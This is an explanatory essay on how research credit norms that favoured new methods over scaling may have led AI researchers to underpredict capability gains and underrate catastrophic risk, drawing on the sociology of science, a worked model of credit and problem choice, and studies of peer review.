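# How academic prestige norms shaped which AI risks researchers took seriously

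## The claim and the background it needs

A prestige norm is a research community's shared sense of which work earns respect, jobs, prizes and citations. For decades many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) gave the most respect to new methods, such as an algorithm, a network design or a proof. They gave less respect to collecting data, getting thousands of chips to work together, or running a known method at a larger size. Since 2012 a large share of the progress in AI has come from this less respected work. Some researchers and commentators think the norm led AI researchers to underrate what larger systems would be able to do, and so to dismiss warnings about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control.

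That is really four claims in a row:

1. The credit link: researchers gave more credit (recognition for a result, from citations to posts and prizes) for methodological novelty than for scaling, which means improving an AI system by using more computing power, data and parameters with much the same method.
2. The belief link: because of this, fewer researchers believed that scaling would work.
3. The forecast link: because they did not believe in scaling, they underpredicted. Before the event, they put too low a figure or probability on gains in capability, meaning what AI systems can do.
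4. The risk link: because they expected so little of future systems, some of the risks looked fanciful to them.

Each "because" needs its own evidence. The fullest statement of the chain, Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), mostly asserts these links without supporting them. Gwern, an independent writer, was responding to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had just announced. The essay says that machine-learning researchers felt "disdain" for scaling, that experts had no coherent model of how AI progress happens, and that their comments on AI risk were therefore "meaningless". It is a polemic and has no measurements of academic credit. Some of its details also fit the simple chain poorly. Gwern had thought the gains from size were already starting to tail off, so prestige within universities and laboratories cannot fully explain the mistake. The essay attributes the experts' reassurances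 to a concern with "supporting the status quo, placating public concern, and remaining respectable". If that is right, a wish to be respectable may have shaped both the forecasts and the statements about risk, without one causing the other.

The question also applies to AI safety research today, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The people who do it also need papers, jobs and the respect of colleagues. If similar rewards steer them, some safety problems may get less work than their importance and tractability warrant. We can't infer from the history whether this is happening, because the rewards may have changed. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) criticizes current publication standards for implicitly demanding large models and complex implementations, which is nearly the opposite of the old grievance.

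### Networks, training and scale

A neural network is a program made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and passes on a result. The weights are the network's parameters and set how strongly one neuron affects another. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history of the field in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit.

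At first the weights are random, so the answers are too. Training improves the answers by adjusting the weights. The computer runs the network on a labelled image and compares the output with the label. It works backwards from the last layer of neurons to the first, calculating for each weight whether a slightly higher value would have brought the output closer to the label. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that helps and moves on to the next image. The backward calculation is called backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986.

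A language model goes through the same process with text. It outputs probabilities for the next word, and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. In a 2022 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped to create GPT-3, explained why this may be more than a narrow skill. If the text is a detective novel and the next word is the culprit's name, a good guess requires some grasp of the plot. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and training it took weeks on thousands of chips.

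Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of arithmetic that the available chips can do. Much of the arithmetic in training can be done at the same time, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia designed for video games. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever used two GPUs to train AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. AlexNet is about the clearest example of scaling in the field's history. The French researcher Yann LeCun had described a network of much the same design in 1998, but it had 60,000 parameters to AlexNet's 60 million.

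Most cases are harder to classify because many papers involve both a new method and scaling. GPT-3 relied on the transformer, a network design from 2017 that made scaling worthwhile because it handles long stretches of text and runs fast on GPUs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers still train larger models but have also made significant gains with new techniques that let a model spend more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers.

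A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which researchers use to compare systems. AlexNet became known for its result on one, a yearly competition with 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Stanford, had created the competition from part of her image collection, ImageNet. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 85 percent of the test pictures, 10 percentage points better than the previous year's winner.

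Sutskever described a side effect of benchmarks to Clearer Thinking. Researchers liked designing algorithms and found building datasets dull, so they mostly used existing ones. But a larger network has more parameters and needs more data to fit them. On a dataset of fixed size, enlarging the network therefore improved results little or not at all, and a researcher who tried it got a genuine negative result. The field's tastes thus shaped its beliefs about network size, without anyone having to be vain or careless.

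### How a result becomes a reputation

Machine-learning researchers usually release a result first as a preprint, a manuscript posted on a public server before formal review. They also submit it to one of the large annual conferences, which count for more in this field than most journals do. A few other researchers read and score each submission, and the organisers decide which to accept. They typically give a small number of the accepted papers a lecture slot and the rest a place in the poster hall, and researchers care which they get. The computer-vision conference to which Li submitted ImageNet in 2009 accepted the paper but gave it only a poster. Understanding AI, drawing on her memoir, reports that she found this "anticlimactic" after years of work.

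Other researchers then cite the work in later papers or ignore it. Hiring committees, funders and company recruiters look at accepted papers and citations, and the positions they offer bring students, money and machines for the next project. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) describes a common understanding that firms let their researchers publish to attract others and to appear to be at the cutting edge. Researchers can also skip some of these steps. Within months of AlexNet's win, Google paid $44 million for a shell company that Hinton and the two students had set up.

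Prestige norms first affect problem choice, a researcher's decision about which question to work on. A doctoral student who has only a few years and needs to publish has good reason to pick a question that reviewers will like, whatever the student privately thinks about scaling. So a prestige norm can reduce the amount of work on large systems without changing anyone's opinion of them.

### Doubt, lack of interest and lack of means

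Researchers who did not work on scaling may have doubted that it would work, found it uninteresting, or been unable to afford it. Accounts of the period often do not distinguish between these reasons.

Hinton, for example, doubted that making networks bigger would be enough. In a podcast interview, Sana's *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, he recalled that Sutskever, then his student, was always saying that a bigger network would work better. Hinton thought this "a bit of a copout" and expected that new ideas would also be needed; he now says that Sutskever was basically right. Hinton had defended neural networks through decades of general scepticism, so he doubted only the claim about size. His doubt was not purely a prediction, since "copout" also expresses disapproval. By his account, he and his colleagues also misjudged hardware, expecting computers to become perhaps 100 times faster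 when the eventual figure was more like a billion.

The clearest example of lack of interest comes from after the doubts had faded. In the follow-up essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), two years after GPT-3, Gwern mocked researchers who by then treated the gains from larger models as obvious and dismissed them as "just 'engineering'". The wording is Gwern's caricature, but the attitude it describes is coherent, because someone can be sure that scaling works and still think it beneath a scientist's attention.

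In the early 1990s, LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size. According to Understanding AI, no chip of the time had the processing power of a 2012 GPU, and even with a big enough supercomputer, he would not have had enough images. He would have lacked both no matter what kind of work the field admired.

People who worked on large models make similar distinctions. Asked what had stood in the way of GPT-3 five years earlier, Sutskever named the need for computing power, a network design that could make good use of it, and the belief that the attempt was a good idea. In his 2024 talk *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, listed expensive computing power, hardware failures and the expertise that large training runs demand separately from the psychological obstacles. The need for a suitable network design is easy to forget, but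 if no known design improves much with size, doubting that scaling works is a correct reading of the evidence.

The three reasons have much the same effect on the published record, which contains few papers about large systems, but they affect the chain differently. Only doubt leads directly to a low forecast. A bored researcher may still forecast well, or may never look at the results that would have changed a low forecast. A researcher without resources may believe in scaling but be unable to act on it, and may also come to doubt it because it is out of reach.

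Cost can produce low expectations in another way. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that, in measurements OpenAI published in 2020, halving a language model's error took about a million times as much computing power. Someone could fully accept this trend and still expect that nobody would pay to continue it very far.

Before the 2020s, according to Forethought, researchers thought it simplistic to believe that scale alone could supply every faculty of intelligent thought. Some prominent researchers still reject that idea. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun as saying that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. A person can hold that view and still correctly predict large gains from the next model. They have underpredicted only if they also gave a figure or a probability for a particular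 gain, and it was too low.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the credit link would be a comparison of review scores, prizes, citations and appointments for papers on new methods with those for papers of similar quality on data, engineering or size. Testimony is weaker evidence, and only some of it concerns credit. Wei's does, listing among the psychological obstacles a mismatch between engineering work and research incentives, which stressed novelty. Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the best-known essay on the subject, says instead that building human knowledge into a system is "personally satisfying" and always helps in the short term. Sutskever's remark about dull datasets is also about enjoyment, and researchers might have both feelings even in a field that gave no prizes.

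The belief link is harder to test because it requires statements about scaling made before the results came in, by people who had the same evidence but depended on academic credit to different degrees. If those who depended on it more were no more doubtful than the others, prestige explains little. There are also rival explanations to rule out. Sutton argues that researchers mostly plan as if the available computing power were constant, when it grows enormously over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. Sutskever thinks that people who work closely with a system feel its limitations so keenly that they cannot imagine it without them. Either tendency could produce doubt about scaling in a community with no prestige norm against it.

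Testing whether disbelief in scaling led to low forecasts requires dated, numerical forecasts and each forecaster's view of scaling. If believers underestimated progress as much as doubters did, disbelief was not the main cause. Believers probably did sometimes underestimate it, because a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or computing power, gives only an average over all the text. Wei breaks this average into many small tasks, such as grammar, world knowledge and arithmetic, and notes that when overall accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the tasks probably do not all improve together. Grammar may not improve at all while arithmetic goes from very poor to usable. A forecaster could therefore trust the formula completely and still be surprised by what the next model could do.

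To study the link between forecasts and judgements of risk, one would want both from the same person, preferably at two different times, to see whether the person's judgement of risk changed when the forecast did. The connection is looser than it may look, since someone who expects very capable systems soon may think they will be easy to control, and someone who expects them in a century may think the danger is serious enough to start work now.

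Any of the four links can therefore hold while the next one fails. Records are probably easiest to find for the credit link, but good evidence for that link does little to support the risk link at the end of the chain. If each link had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the whole chain would have about a 41 percent chance.

The question about safety research needs a different test, because no later event, like the arrival of GPT-3, shows which problems deserved more work. Someone has to first set a standard for importance and tractability, then compare it with where the work goes. A gap would show that a problem is neglected, but it wouldn't be enough to blame prestige, because funding, access to models and the difficulty of a problem also affect what people work on.

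## How scientific credit steers the choice of problems

In 1957 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why otherwise dignified scientists fight so hard over who discovered something first. He answered that they regard a discovery as the property of whoever makes it. A scientist gives the discovery away by publishing it and keeps only the recognition. Philosophers call the custom of giving that recognition to the first discoverer the priority rule. Runners-up get "little or nothing", as Romero put it in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017).

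Merton later described the Matthew effect, in which the better-known of two scientists tends to get more credit for work of similar quality. Because recognition also brings resources for the next project, small early differences can grow. Choosing an odd problem is therefore probably less risky for an established researcher than for an unknown one.

Merton described scientists as broadly agreeing on what a discovery is and competing to make it. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in 1975 that they also compete over what should count as good science. A scientist's rivals are usually the only people qualified to judge the work. Their recognition is a kind of capital that the scientist can build up and turn into posts, funding and influence over the standards. Someone whose capital comes from one method has good reason to defend standards that make the method look important. Newcomers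 can follow what Bourdieu called a succession strategy, doing excellent work by the existing standards and gradually inheriting the leaders' position. They can also try subversion, which means changing the standards, but they risk getting no recognition because their judges have the most to lose from the change.

### Dividing people among approaches

Competition for credit may still be good for knowledge. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist a better chance, so every chemist, being rational, uses them, and the problem remains unsolved. A few should have built models, because one more chemist using X-rays adds very little when everyone else already does.

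The example depends on the difference between believing in an approach and working on it. Kitcher argued that believing the better-supported theory while working on the other is reasonable only when a researcher takes account of what everyone else is doing. He thought it made little sense for a solitary truth-seeker, since work on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more falsehood.

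Kitcher made the problem precise with return functions, which give a method's chance of success when n people work on it. In one version each additional person helps less than the one before. With N people in total, the community should then split whenever

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances of success with unlimited effort, where p₁ is the larger, and k measures how quickly a method's chance of success approaches that limit as more people work on it. So dividing people between the methods makes sense if there are many people, if k is large, or if p₁ and p₂ are fairly close.

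Researchers who want credit may spread out across different approaches without anyone planning it. They look for an approach that is promising but not crowded, because a crowd lowers their chance of being first. Strevens (2003) argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the priority rule is especially well suited to allocating resources efficiently among research programmes.

### A worked example

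Suppose 100 researchers each choose between approach A and approach B. If n choose A, it succeeds with probability 0.9n/(n + 30). If m choose B, it succeeds with probability 0.5m/(m + 10). A's probability of success can approach 90 percent, but only with many researchers, while B's rises faster with the first few researchers but always stays below 50 percent.

A success earns one unit of credit, and everyone who worked on the approach expects an equal share. (A race in which the winner takes everything gives the same average, provided that the racers are equally able.) Dividing each chance of success by the number of people, and putting m = 100 − n, gives the credit that each person expects:

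Each person on A: 0.9/(n + 30)

Each person on B: 0.5/(110 − n)

With 50 people on each, someone on A expects 0.011 units and someone on B only 0.008. People therefore move to A, which crowds A and empties B, until the two are equal:

0.9/(n + 30) = 0.5/(110 − n)

0.9(110 − n) = 0.5(n + 30)

99 − 0.9n = 0.5n + 15

n = 84/1.4 = 60

The researchers settle with 60 on A and 40 on B. Each expects 0.01 units of credit, and nobody would gain by switching. A's chance of success is 0.60 and B's is 0.40.

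Now suppose the community respects A less, so that success with A earns only 5/9 of a unit. For any given number of people, A is exactly as likely to succeed as before, but the credit for each person on A falls to 0.5/(n + 30). The condition becomes

0.5/(n + 30) = 0.5/(110 − n)

so n + 30 = 110 − n, and n = 40. A third of the people on A have left. A's chance falls from 0.60 to 0.51, and B's rises from 0.40 to 0.43.

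The last column below assumes that the success of one approach does not affect the other's chance.

| | People on A | People on B | A's chance | B's chance | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A | 100 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Equal credit | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| A earns 5/9 of the credit | 40 | 60 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Best possible split | 76 | 24 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

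All 100 researchers know both formulas throughout, so the 20 who leave A because of the discount do so only because it earns them less credit. Their leaving could then create real doubts about A, because it raises A's failure rate from 40 to 49 percent, and someone who saw the failures without knowing how few people had tried would think less of A.

Even with the discount, the community does better than if everyone had chosen A. But equal credit would not be ideal, because the best split would require success with A to earn about 1.7 times as much credit as success with B. Reviewing earlier work in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) note that seemingly unfair features of credit, such as the Matthew effect, can support an efficient distribution of scientists, but that in other cases the credit system cannot be adjusted finely enough to produce one. So unequal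 credit for two approaches is not by itself evidence that a field is making a mistake.

### What the example leaves out

For AI, perhaps the most important thing the formulas above omit is critical mass. In them, the first person on A adds more than anyone who comes later. Kitcher also considered methods whose chances of success grow slowly at first, then quickly once enough people work on them. Suppose A follows his S-shaped curve and reaches its 90 percent ceiling with 60 people. Even with full credit, a lone researcher on A would expect about 0.0007 units, against 0.0046 for each of the 99 on B. If 40 people moved together, each would expect 0.017, more than twice as much as the people who stayed on B. But nobody has a reason to go first, so an approach that needs expensive shared equipment could go without researchers for a long time, even in a community that had nothing against it.

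The researchers in the model also know both chances of success exactly, whereas AI researchers disagreed about those chances. They face no costs and care only about their average credit. A doctoral student with one chance to get a job might reasonably prefer a small, reliable reward to one that is larger on average but carries a high risk of nothing. Small changes in assumptions can also change the results of such models. On a project page also titled *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models don't support the claim that the priority rule ensures the best division of labour.

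In the example, a success is final, but real findings are often wrong. Romero argues that the case for the priority rule rests on strong assumptions about replicability, meaning whether a finding holds up when the work is repeated. The rule also discourages people from checking earlier findings, since anyone who does so is second by definition. The example's equal shares are also unrealistic. Rubin and Schneider (2021) argue that when several people make the same discovery, members of marginalised groups can lose out on credit because of the community's social structure, even if they are just as skilled and nobody is biased against them.

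The example also doesn't explain why A is discounted. If Bourdieu was right, researchers set such discounts themselves. Once 60 people work on B, most of the available reviewers do too, and they might keep the discount in place. Researchers can test whether reviewers favour work that resembles their own.

### What risky research earns

Most of the good measurements come from biomedicine, where librarians label papers with standard keywords. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals whenever they appeared in the same abstract. Of the links in papers from 1983 to 2008, 85.8 percent repeated a known link, 12.4 percent connected two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 percent brought in a chemical new to the network, which the researchers call a jump.

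The mix hardly changed over 25 years, although the number of possible new links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Many of the possible links must be worthless, but the researchers seem not to have responded to the growing choice at all.

Novel papers earned more citations. Papers with only known links received 8.38 on average, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. But these averages leave out projects that never led to a paper. To maximise expected citations, a scientist should try a new chemical only if the project's chance of publication is at least 65 percent (8.38/12.90) of a safe project's chance. For a new link, the figure is 76 percent. Foster and colleagues think risky projects are unlikely to do this well, though they could not check, because failed projects leave no abstracts. If they are right, scientists can expect more citations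 from safe work.

Prizes seem to go to scientists who take risks. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links more often than other scientists did, and Foster and colleagues suggest that some scientists take risks in the hope of this sort of recognition. All of this evidence is correlational. Very able scientists may take more risks and win more prizes without one causing the other.

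If fear of failure makes scientists cautious, more patient funders should get bolder research. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, examined this by comparing life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The Howard Hughes institute tolerates early failure and leaves people free to experiment, while the NIH grants had shorter review cycles and were less forgiving. The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved more into new lines of work. This is some evidence that the terms of funding change what people study. But the institute chose its scientists rather than assigning funding at random, so it may have spotted promise that the statistical matching missed.

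### How reviewers treat novelty

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease and received 150. The experimenters recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores on a ten-point scale. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

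For each pair of proposal and evaluator, Boudreau and colleagues compared the proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, with a difference of roughly one point between the closest and most distant pairs. This effect is causal because proposals were randomly assigned to evaluators. It counts against the simplest version of the worry that reviewers protect their own approach. In the worked example, reviewers who worked on B might well be harsher on B. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more of a proposal's faults.

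They also measured novelty, as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. At low levels of novelty, scores rose as proposals became more novel, and the penalty for novelty fell mostly on the most novel fifth. A straight line fitted to the scores misses this initial rise, showing only a fall of 2.67 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel.

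This result is weaker than the one about expertise. Researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to a proposal while keeping everything else about it the same, so the analysis relies on statistical controls for features such as the proposal's length and the author's publication record. It also covers only 689 pairs. Very novel proposals may really be worse on average. Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that evaluators misread ideas outside their knowledge, which would penalise unusual work even in a field with no prestige norm against it.

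*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), however, cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to select the proposals that people had rated as more novel. That result is also correlational, but it makes it unlikely that reviewers dislike novelty in general.

### Stars, departments and habits

A field's most eminent people may discourage others from entering it without ever reviewing their work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. They grouped papers on similar topics into narrow subfields. They compared, before and after each death, the 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive.

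After the star died, former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison subfields, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The increase was larger for important work, at about 38 percent for papers that ended up in the top 1 percent by citations. Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or nothing in the subfield before. Losing the star probably caused these changes, because the two groups of subfields had followed similar paths beforehand and the timing of a death, especially a sudden one, has little to do with the state of a research topic.

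It is less clear why the newcomers had stayed away. Formal gatekeeping by the stars can't explain much, because in the five years before their deaths only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grants for the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. More newcomers arrived where the star had been especially eminent, and seemingly fewer where the remaining researchers were a close-knit group or held influential positions. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders don't want to challenge a famous figure. But these comparisons between subfields are correlational, and some of the differences are not statistically significant.

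Prestige may also affect which ideas spread between universities. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018) followed five topics through the 205 computer science departments in the US and Canada that grant doctorates. It recorded when someone in a department first published on a topic, and whether that person was a new hire who already worked on it. Hiring accounted for 88 of 241 adoptions, or 37 percent, and in 81 percent of those cases the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. The 81 percent figure is less striking given that only about 12 percent of the computer scientists in the data worked at a university more prestigious than the one where they had trained.

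Morgan and colleagues shuffled paper titles among authors to see how many such cases would arise by chance. For four of the topics, hiring explained more adoptions than chance did. The exception was deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Of the departments that took it up, 35 percent did so through hiring, compared with 34 percent in the shuffled data. Morgan and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some cases, or that deep learning was so popular that existing staff took it up themselves. Their strongest claim, that ideas from prestigious universities spread further than equally good ideas from elsewhere, comes from simulations on the hiring network rather than observations of real ideas.

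Researchers can keep favoring the same topics even when no person or department dominates their field. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, asked why biologists study some human genes so much more than others. The 16 percent of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015. Twenty-seven percent of genes had never had a full publication devoted to them.

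A gene's importance explains part of the pattern. The most studied genes were three to five times more likely than the least studied to show certain genetic signs of importance, but they received 13 times as much attention. Convenience also explains a good deal of the pattern. Stoeger and colleagues could predict the number of papers on a gene fairly well from 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as the amount of the gene's product in cells. Many of these features made genes easier to study with older techniques. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual numbers of papers, where 1 would mean that the model put the genes in exactly the right order. The correlation rose to 0.87 when they added the number of papers on related genes in other organisms.

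This evidence is again correlational, and it doesn't separate the effect of credit from that of habit or convenience. But a lack of means can no longer fully explain why some genes are neglected, since databases already held information that could guide experiments on 83 percent of the genes without a full publication. Stoeger and colleagues found signs that working on little-studied genes may put junior scientists' careers at risk. Even grant schemes for exploratory research reproduced the old imbalance toward well-studied genes.

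A follow-up study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024), reports that experiments measuring thousands of genes at once often pick out little-studied ones, but biologists drop these genes when they summarise and write up the results. Later studies keep the same focus. Someone who read only the papers would not learn that the ignored genes had turned up in the data. Credit could affect beliefs in the same way if researchers see promising results for an unfashionable approach but don't think them worth writing about.

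### Two kinds of novelty

These studies and the complaint about AI research can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other, because "novelty" covers two quite different things. In biomedicine, familiar work appears to earn more citations on average, and evaluators in one experiment marked down the most novel proposals. Critics of AI research say that their field gave too much credit for novelty.

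A researcher can invent a new method while keeping a research programme's question, benchmark and idea of progress, so reviewers know how to judge the result. Other work crosses programmes. It may bring in an approach from a different tradition, or require colleagues to accept a kind of contribution they do not normally count. A field can richly reward new methods within its programme but give little credit to work that crosses programmes. Work on scaling, for example, offered little new method but required researchers to treat size itself as a contribution.

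Several findings fit this distinction. The medical school evaluators liked modest novelty and marked down only extreme novelty. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans divided their network into clusters of closely related chemicals, which roughly correspond to subfields. Winners of the most elite prizes stood out for new links *within* clusters, as well as for new chemicals. Foster and colleagues think these links attract attention because a community already cares about them. The newcomers who arrived after a star's death mostly worked on the subfield's usual questions but drew on literature from outside it. Their work was often highly cited, so a lack of good ideas probably wasn't what had kept them out.

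However, none of these studies tested the distinction directly. A pair of keywords can be new because someone applied a new technique to an old question, or because someone asked a question that no one in the field recognises. The studies also measured different rewards. A grant panel has to guess whether an idea will work, while citations and prizes come after the result is known, so an idea that does badly with a panel could still earn them later.

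AI may also differ from the fields studied. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences with other patterns of collaboration, and all of these measurements come from biomedicine except the work on computer-science departments. A machine-learning researcher can often try a new method on an existing benchmark within days, whereas a biologist may spend years on a new molecule before learning that it has no effect. AI researchers could therefore produce many new methods even if their field rewarded novelty no more than biomedicine does.

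## What machine-learning research rewards

Evidence of whether AI research rewarded novelty unusually well can come from what authors stress in successful papers, what conference organisers ask reviewers to look for, and which papers reviewers accept. These are better evidence than the large number of new methods in the field, which isn't enough by itself.

### What authors stress

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) analysed 100 of the most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. Authors write such papers to persuade reviewers, so the qualities they stress are a reasonable guide to what they think reviewers want.

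Six researchers read more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, noting every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles from earlier work and added other values as they found them. For 40 percent of the papers, two people coded the same paper. These pairs agreed 87 percent of the time on individual sentences, but only moderately on which values a whole paper expressed (0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more closely on how the values ranked overall.

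| Value | Share of papers expressing it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

A paper can count towards all six values, so the ranking doesn't show which ones reviewers found most persuasive. How authors used each word is more informative. "Novelty" mostly meant a new method or theoretical result, and very few authors promoted their work as an existing method applied to a new area, which fits the complaint about AI research. "Performance" usually meant a better score than earlier work on some dataset.

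"Efficiency" fits the complaint less well. Only 15 percent of the papers that promoted efficiency also promoted low resource use, and many authors presented efficiency as a way to handle larger models or datasets. The field was therefore willing to credit people who made scaling easier by inventing faster methods, but not necessarily those who used these methods to train larger models.

Birhane and colleagues did not compare the papers they studied with rejected or rarely cited ones, which may contain the same claims. They also pooled papers from the two decades. In a side analysis, they trained a simple text classifier on their annotations and ran it on NeurIPS papers back to 1987. Talk of performance seemed to become gradually more common, but they advise caution, partly because they had trained the classifier only on later papers. The combination of values is probably not unique to machine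 learning, since *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) lists performance and novelty among ten popular values in computer science generally.

Only two of the 100 papers mentioned that the work might have negative consequences, and only one of those discussed them. A paper could evidently be very successful without mentioning harm, whatever its authors privately thought about the dangers of AI.

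### What organisers ask for

In 2014, NeurIPS told its reviewers to consider quality, clarity, originality and significance. A paper could be original if it posed a new problem, took a new approach or combined familiar techniques in a new way, and significant if it provided unique data or demonstrably improved on the best existing results. A paper with a large dataset or a much better score could therefore have done well.

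But reviewers gave a separate impact score with only two options: "different enough from typical submissions" to have a potentially major impact, or "incremental and unlikely to have much impact". A reviewer who thought that a larger version of a known network would matter a great deal, without being very different, had no suitable option. AAAI, a general AI conference, went further in 2021 by reserving the lowest score on one criterion for papers whose main ideas "are not novel or represent incremental advances".

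Most current reviewing guidelines are more relaxed about novelty and top results. The NeurIPS (2026) instructions say that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method", and that new insights from evaluating existing methods are equally valuable. ICML reminds reviewers that applying existing ideas to a new domain can be original. ICLR, a conference founded for deep learning, says that a paper can be valuable without state-of-the-art results (the best scores so far). Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language-technology conferences, has let authors report reviewers who call a paper "not novel" without giving references. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, still has reviewers rate novelty on a scale that starts at "Ground-breaking".

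Organisers presumably write such reminders because some reviewers demand new methods or record scores. But the guidelines are weak evidence of how often this happens, and reviewers may not follow them. *Are We Truly Innovating?* (2026), an analysis of more than 100,000 reviews from leading AI conferences, calls reviewers' judgements of originality opaque and inconsistent.

### How much depends on the reviewers

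NeurIPS has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26 percent.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. Each committee accepted 22.7 percent on average, so if they had decided at random, they would have disagreed on 35 percent (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. They agreed even less on which papers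 to highlight. One committee picked 29 for lectures or "spotlights" and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated that about half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions peculiar to one reviewer. They give novelty as an example of a subjective criterion. Among accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between review scores and later citations. One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. The rejection of a paper that became famous is therefore poor evidence of prejudice against that kind of work, since different reviewers might well have accepted it.

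These experiments can't rule out a shared prejudice either. If both committees disliked engineering papers, they would agree to reject them, and this would count as consistency. Randomness in reviewing doesn't cancel out such a prejudice. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, after correction for harsh and lenient reviewers, the part of a score that reviewers share has a variance of 1.28 and the part peculiar to each reviewer has a variance of 1.27. The average of three reviewers' scores therefore has a standard deviation of √(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 1.3 points. If the conference accepts the top 23 percent and every reviewer takes half a point off a paper because its method is not new, the paper's chance of acceptance falls from 23 percent to about 13 percent. If this happened to only a few papers, the committees would disagree about as often as before.

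### The case against demanding novelty

Such a penalty could hurt the field as well as the authors. In *Transformative research focus considered harmful*, Cooper and Licato (2022) base their argument on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientific revolutions depend on long periods in which researchers accept the current theory and work out its details. By doing so, they discover where it fails, and therefore what a better theory would have to explain.

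Kuhn described three kinds of ordinary work that often help make breakthroughs possible: explaining anomalies from earlier experiments, applying a standard solution to a new problem, and collecting data to extend a theory. Reviewers can dismiss any of these as "incremental", and Cooper and Licato argue that doing so routinely delays the breakthroughs reviewers hope for. Training a known kind of network at a much larger size would fit Kuhn's description quite well, although Cooper and Licato don't make that comparison.

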